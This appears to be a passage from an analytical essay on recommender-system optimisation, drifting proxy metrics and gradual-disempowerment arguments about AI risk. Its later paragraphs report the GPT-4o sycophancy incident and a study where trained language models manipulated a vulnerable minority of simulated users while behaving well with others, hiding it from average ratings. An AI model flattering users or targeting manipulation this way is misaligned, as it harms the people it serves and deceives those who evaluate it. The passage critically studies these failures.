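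This shows that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can lead a system to follow it. It can't show how real people respond, because the researchers wrote the rules for how their artificial users changed. If real political preferences hardly change in response to a feed, there will be little for a system to exploit.

Evidence from real users is mixed, and none of it measures how predictable they become. The YouTube experiments found little sign that recommendations push people toward extremes, but X's ranked feed did shift some opinions. At Netflix, better recommendations slightly widened the range of titles people watched, though Russell's account might suggest the range would narrow.

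To test the claim directly, a company would have to randomly assign users to short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders for many months. It would then show both groups the same random selection of items and use a single fixed model to predict their clicks. The model has to be fixed because predictions normally improve as a company collects more data, even if its users haven't changed. None of the field studies did this. So Russell has described something that could happen and does happen to simulated users, but his claims about fascism and democracy go far beyond the evidence. A simpler explanation for Facebook's drift toward political attacks is that parties saw which posts did well and wrote more of them.

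Even a small effect on preferences would complicate the defence that users got what they wanted, because someone would have to decide whether their earlier or later wants count. Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues examined eight possible answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be of much use. YouTube, not its users, chose to ask people about a video after they have watched it, a defensible choice that favours their later wants.

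### Outcomes nobody chose

Other writers on AI risk reach Russell's conclusion without assuming that software alters anyone's mind. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about companies, police forces and governments in general rather than feeds. He argues that trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure, and that machine learning makes it far more powerful. Goals that are hard to measure still depend on human reasoning, which falls behind. Institutions therefore pursue proxies, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer complaints in place of less crime. The proxies serve people well at first but later diverge from what people wanted. Christiano expects no obvious moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong.

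YouTube in 2011 is a small example of this, since views were rising and the team was happy. Facebook's first year with its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric is a larger one. Facebook's later experience is a weaker example, because staff had noticed what was happening within months, traced part of it to a particular term in the formula and tested a remedy that worked. They understood the problem well enough but had trouble getting permission to act.

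Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. In their account, as software takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from human interests without any AI system seeking power, and anyone who resists this shift loses ground to competitors who don't. Recommenders matter to this argument mainly because they already influence which parts of a culture spread.

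So far recommenders fit the argument only in part. Platforms still need people to watch, and until recently they needed people to make everything worth watching. BuzzFeed and the Polish party had some leverage when they complained because Facebook needed publishers and parties to keep posting. If Meta can fill feeds with AI-generated video, as Zuckerberg expects, producers will lose that leverage. Viewers will keep theirs as long as they can stop watching, but self-control problems and friends who stay on the app already make stopping harder.

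### Delegating the work and delegating the aim

Every platform delegates execution: people set a target, and software selects which items to show each user. People would be delegating the choice of goals too if they let the system's results determine what the target should be. The difference matters for responsibility because managers who delegate only execution can still judge the results and change the target, but they give up their independent idea of success if they also delegate the goal.

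People chose the goal metric at each of these companies, but some smaller choices were automated, such as the weights tuned by search programs. A team that picks its survey questions by how well the answers predict return visits is using retention to define a good experience.

The most important decisions that executives delegated to metrics were about which changes to launch. If managers reject every change that lowers the goal metric, including fixes for problems the metric causes, a platform can favor comments over accuracy without anyone deciding that it should. Executives can still make exceptions, as YouTube's did for tabloid videos. The claim that nobody chose the outcome is therefore convincing for the first months after a new metric is introduced, but much less so for later years. Negligence law can apply to both periods because liability depends on whether the company took reasonable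 care, even if nobody wanted the harm.

OpenAI went through a short version of the same sequence in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and the model began to praise bad ideas and validate people's doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

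Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues had seen something similar in simulation when they trained language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the manipulation.

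OpenAI's managers gave measured user preference more weight than their testers' judgement, much as Facebook's had favoured MSI over their researchers' warnings. But OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout, while Facebook took about three years to reduce the weight of an angry reaction to zero. The model's flattery was easy to notice, and users were posting examples within hours. OpenAI also had the previous model ready to restore, and no publishers or political parties had spent years learning to write for the new one.
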